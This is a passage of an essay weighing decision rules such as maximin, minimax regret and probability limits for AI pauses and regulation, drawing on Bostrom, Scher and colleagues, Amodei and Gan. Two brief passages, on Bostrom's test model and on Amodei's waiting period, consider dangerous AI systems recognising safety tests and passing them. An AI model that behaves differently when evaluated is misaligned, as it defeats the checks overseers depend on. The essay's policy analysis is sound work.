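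Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we would give up by following maximin to avoid it. In the invented example, following maximin means giving up 10 to avoid a loss of 1,000, so it looks reasonable. These questions involve some of the quantities that regret measures, but Sunstein leaves the final choice to judgement. He also accepts that waiting for information can turn an uncertain danger into one with known probabilities, so evidence has a role in his approach that it lacks under strict maximin.

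Bostrom's objection is that pausing is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, if ageing can be cured. Launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

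$$(1-x)\times1400>40.$$

With these numbers, maximin would still reject the launch, because it might leave people with nothing instead of 40 years. Minimax regret would now accept it, since refusing could forgo 1,360 years and launching could lose only 40. A perfect test would be worth 40 years under minimax regret, but an imperfect one would have to be right more than 97% of the time to be worth anything, because a false alarm could forgo 1,360 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the possible gain would be 20 years and minimax regret would reject the launch again.

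Whether minimax regret favours caution therefore depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would put the loss far above 40 years, and he notes that very long delays can then be justified.

Some delay is usually best in Bostrom's more detailed models. He expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks or months after researchers have the actual system, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid progress. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to wait for those gains and then launch.

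One model also includes tests, and its decision maker starts with equal probabilities for seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. A system with a risk of $r$ fails each test with probability $r$. A system with a 10% risk therefore has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row, and one with a 20% risk has a 33% chance, so the tests are poor at telling these apart. They are much better at identifying a system that is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and later after failures. But the model assumes that the most dangerous systems usually fail. If those systems were the best at recognising tests, a run of passes would be much less reassuring.

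Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A pause that comes too early might leave people unwilling to accept a later one that would do more good.

Scher and colleagues reject the gamble. They say many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and consider this unacceptable because other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Their proposed agreement would ban AI training above a certain amount of computation and monitor smaller projects, with the United States and China leading enforcement. They accept that this could postpone superintelligence for decades.

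Unlike maximin, a probability limit would allow development to restart once the probability was low enough. Suppose the limit were 1%. Someone who began with a 10% chance of hard alignment and saw the system pass an honest 95% test would lower that chance to about 0.6%, and could proceed. A probability limit can therefore give value to a test that has none under minimax regret. But the limit doesn't depend on the benefits of proceeding, so it would be the same whether AI could cure every disease or only make office work easier. Scher and colleagues would also need far more convincing evidence than a single test, since they think nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence.

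Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants AI's benefits, doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. His legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

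If waiting causes a loss of 1 per year in the invented example, a 90-day wait would cause a loss of 0.25 and a 14-day wait a loss of 0.04. Improving a test from 99% to 99.1% accuracy would lower maximum regret by 1, so even a small improvement in the evidence could justify the longer wait. Waiting would achieve nothing if the company only repeated tests that the model recognised. The outside testing and the evaluators therefore matter at least as much as the length of the wait.

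Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. They disagree more about the facts than about the decision rule. If alignment is easy enough for careful companies to solve in the time they gain, Amodei's plan captures most of the benefit. If it isn't, short waits would only postpone the catastrophe, unless companies decided to stop because of what they learned while waiting. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

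Gan works out how much a regulator must know about safety research before it can promise to limit both danger and delay. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI progresses at full speed, taking 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In his model, the regulator allows a delay of at most 12 months, because a foreign rival might catch up after that. It also caps the combined catastrophe risk from the three leading companies at about 5% a month.

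Without any safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous for this ceiling by the end, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the companies devoted all their computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The total would be 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% ($17.2/30$) as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

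Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of his estimate. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety research. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they can follow their original path of development with a smaller share of it. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

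Evidence matters to such a regulator if it raises the lowest productivity they have to allow for. Raising it from 40% to 50% of Gan's estimate would not make the promises possible, but raising it from 50% to 70% would. Stronger evidence would also reduce customers' losses. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least Gan's estimate, seven and a half months of initial research would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%. But a regulator who had to pay for the evidence in advance couldn't be sure that it would turn out so well. The patient registry was worthless under maximin for the same reason.

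Gan also models when to pause. An extra month of safety research makes all later development less dangerous, but it exposes people to the current model for another month. Under his main assumptions, a 12-month pause is best at the beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting until month nine is better only if later models make safety research much more productive and half of what researchers learn from early models becomes useless. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for the early one. The advantage of waiting could be larger if Bostrom is right that research improves sharply once the actual system exists, but Gan notes that a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the risk limit.
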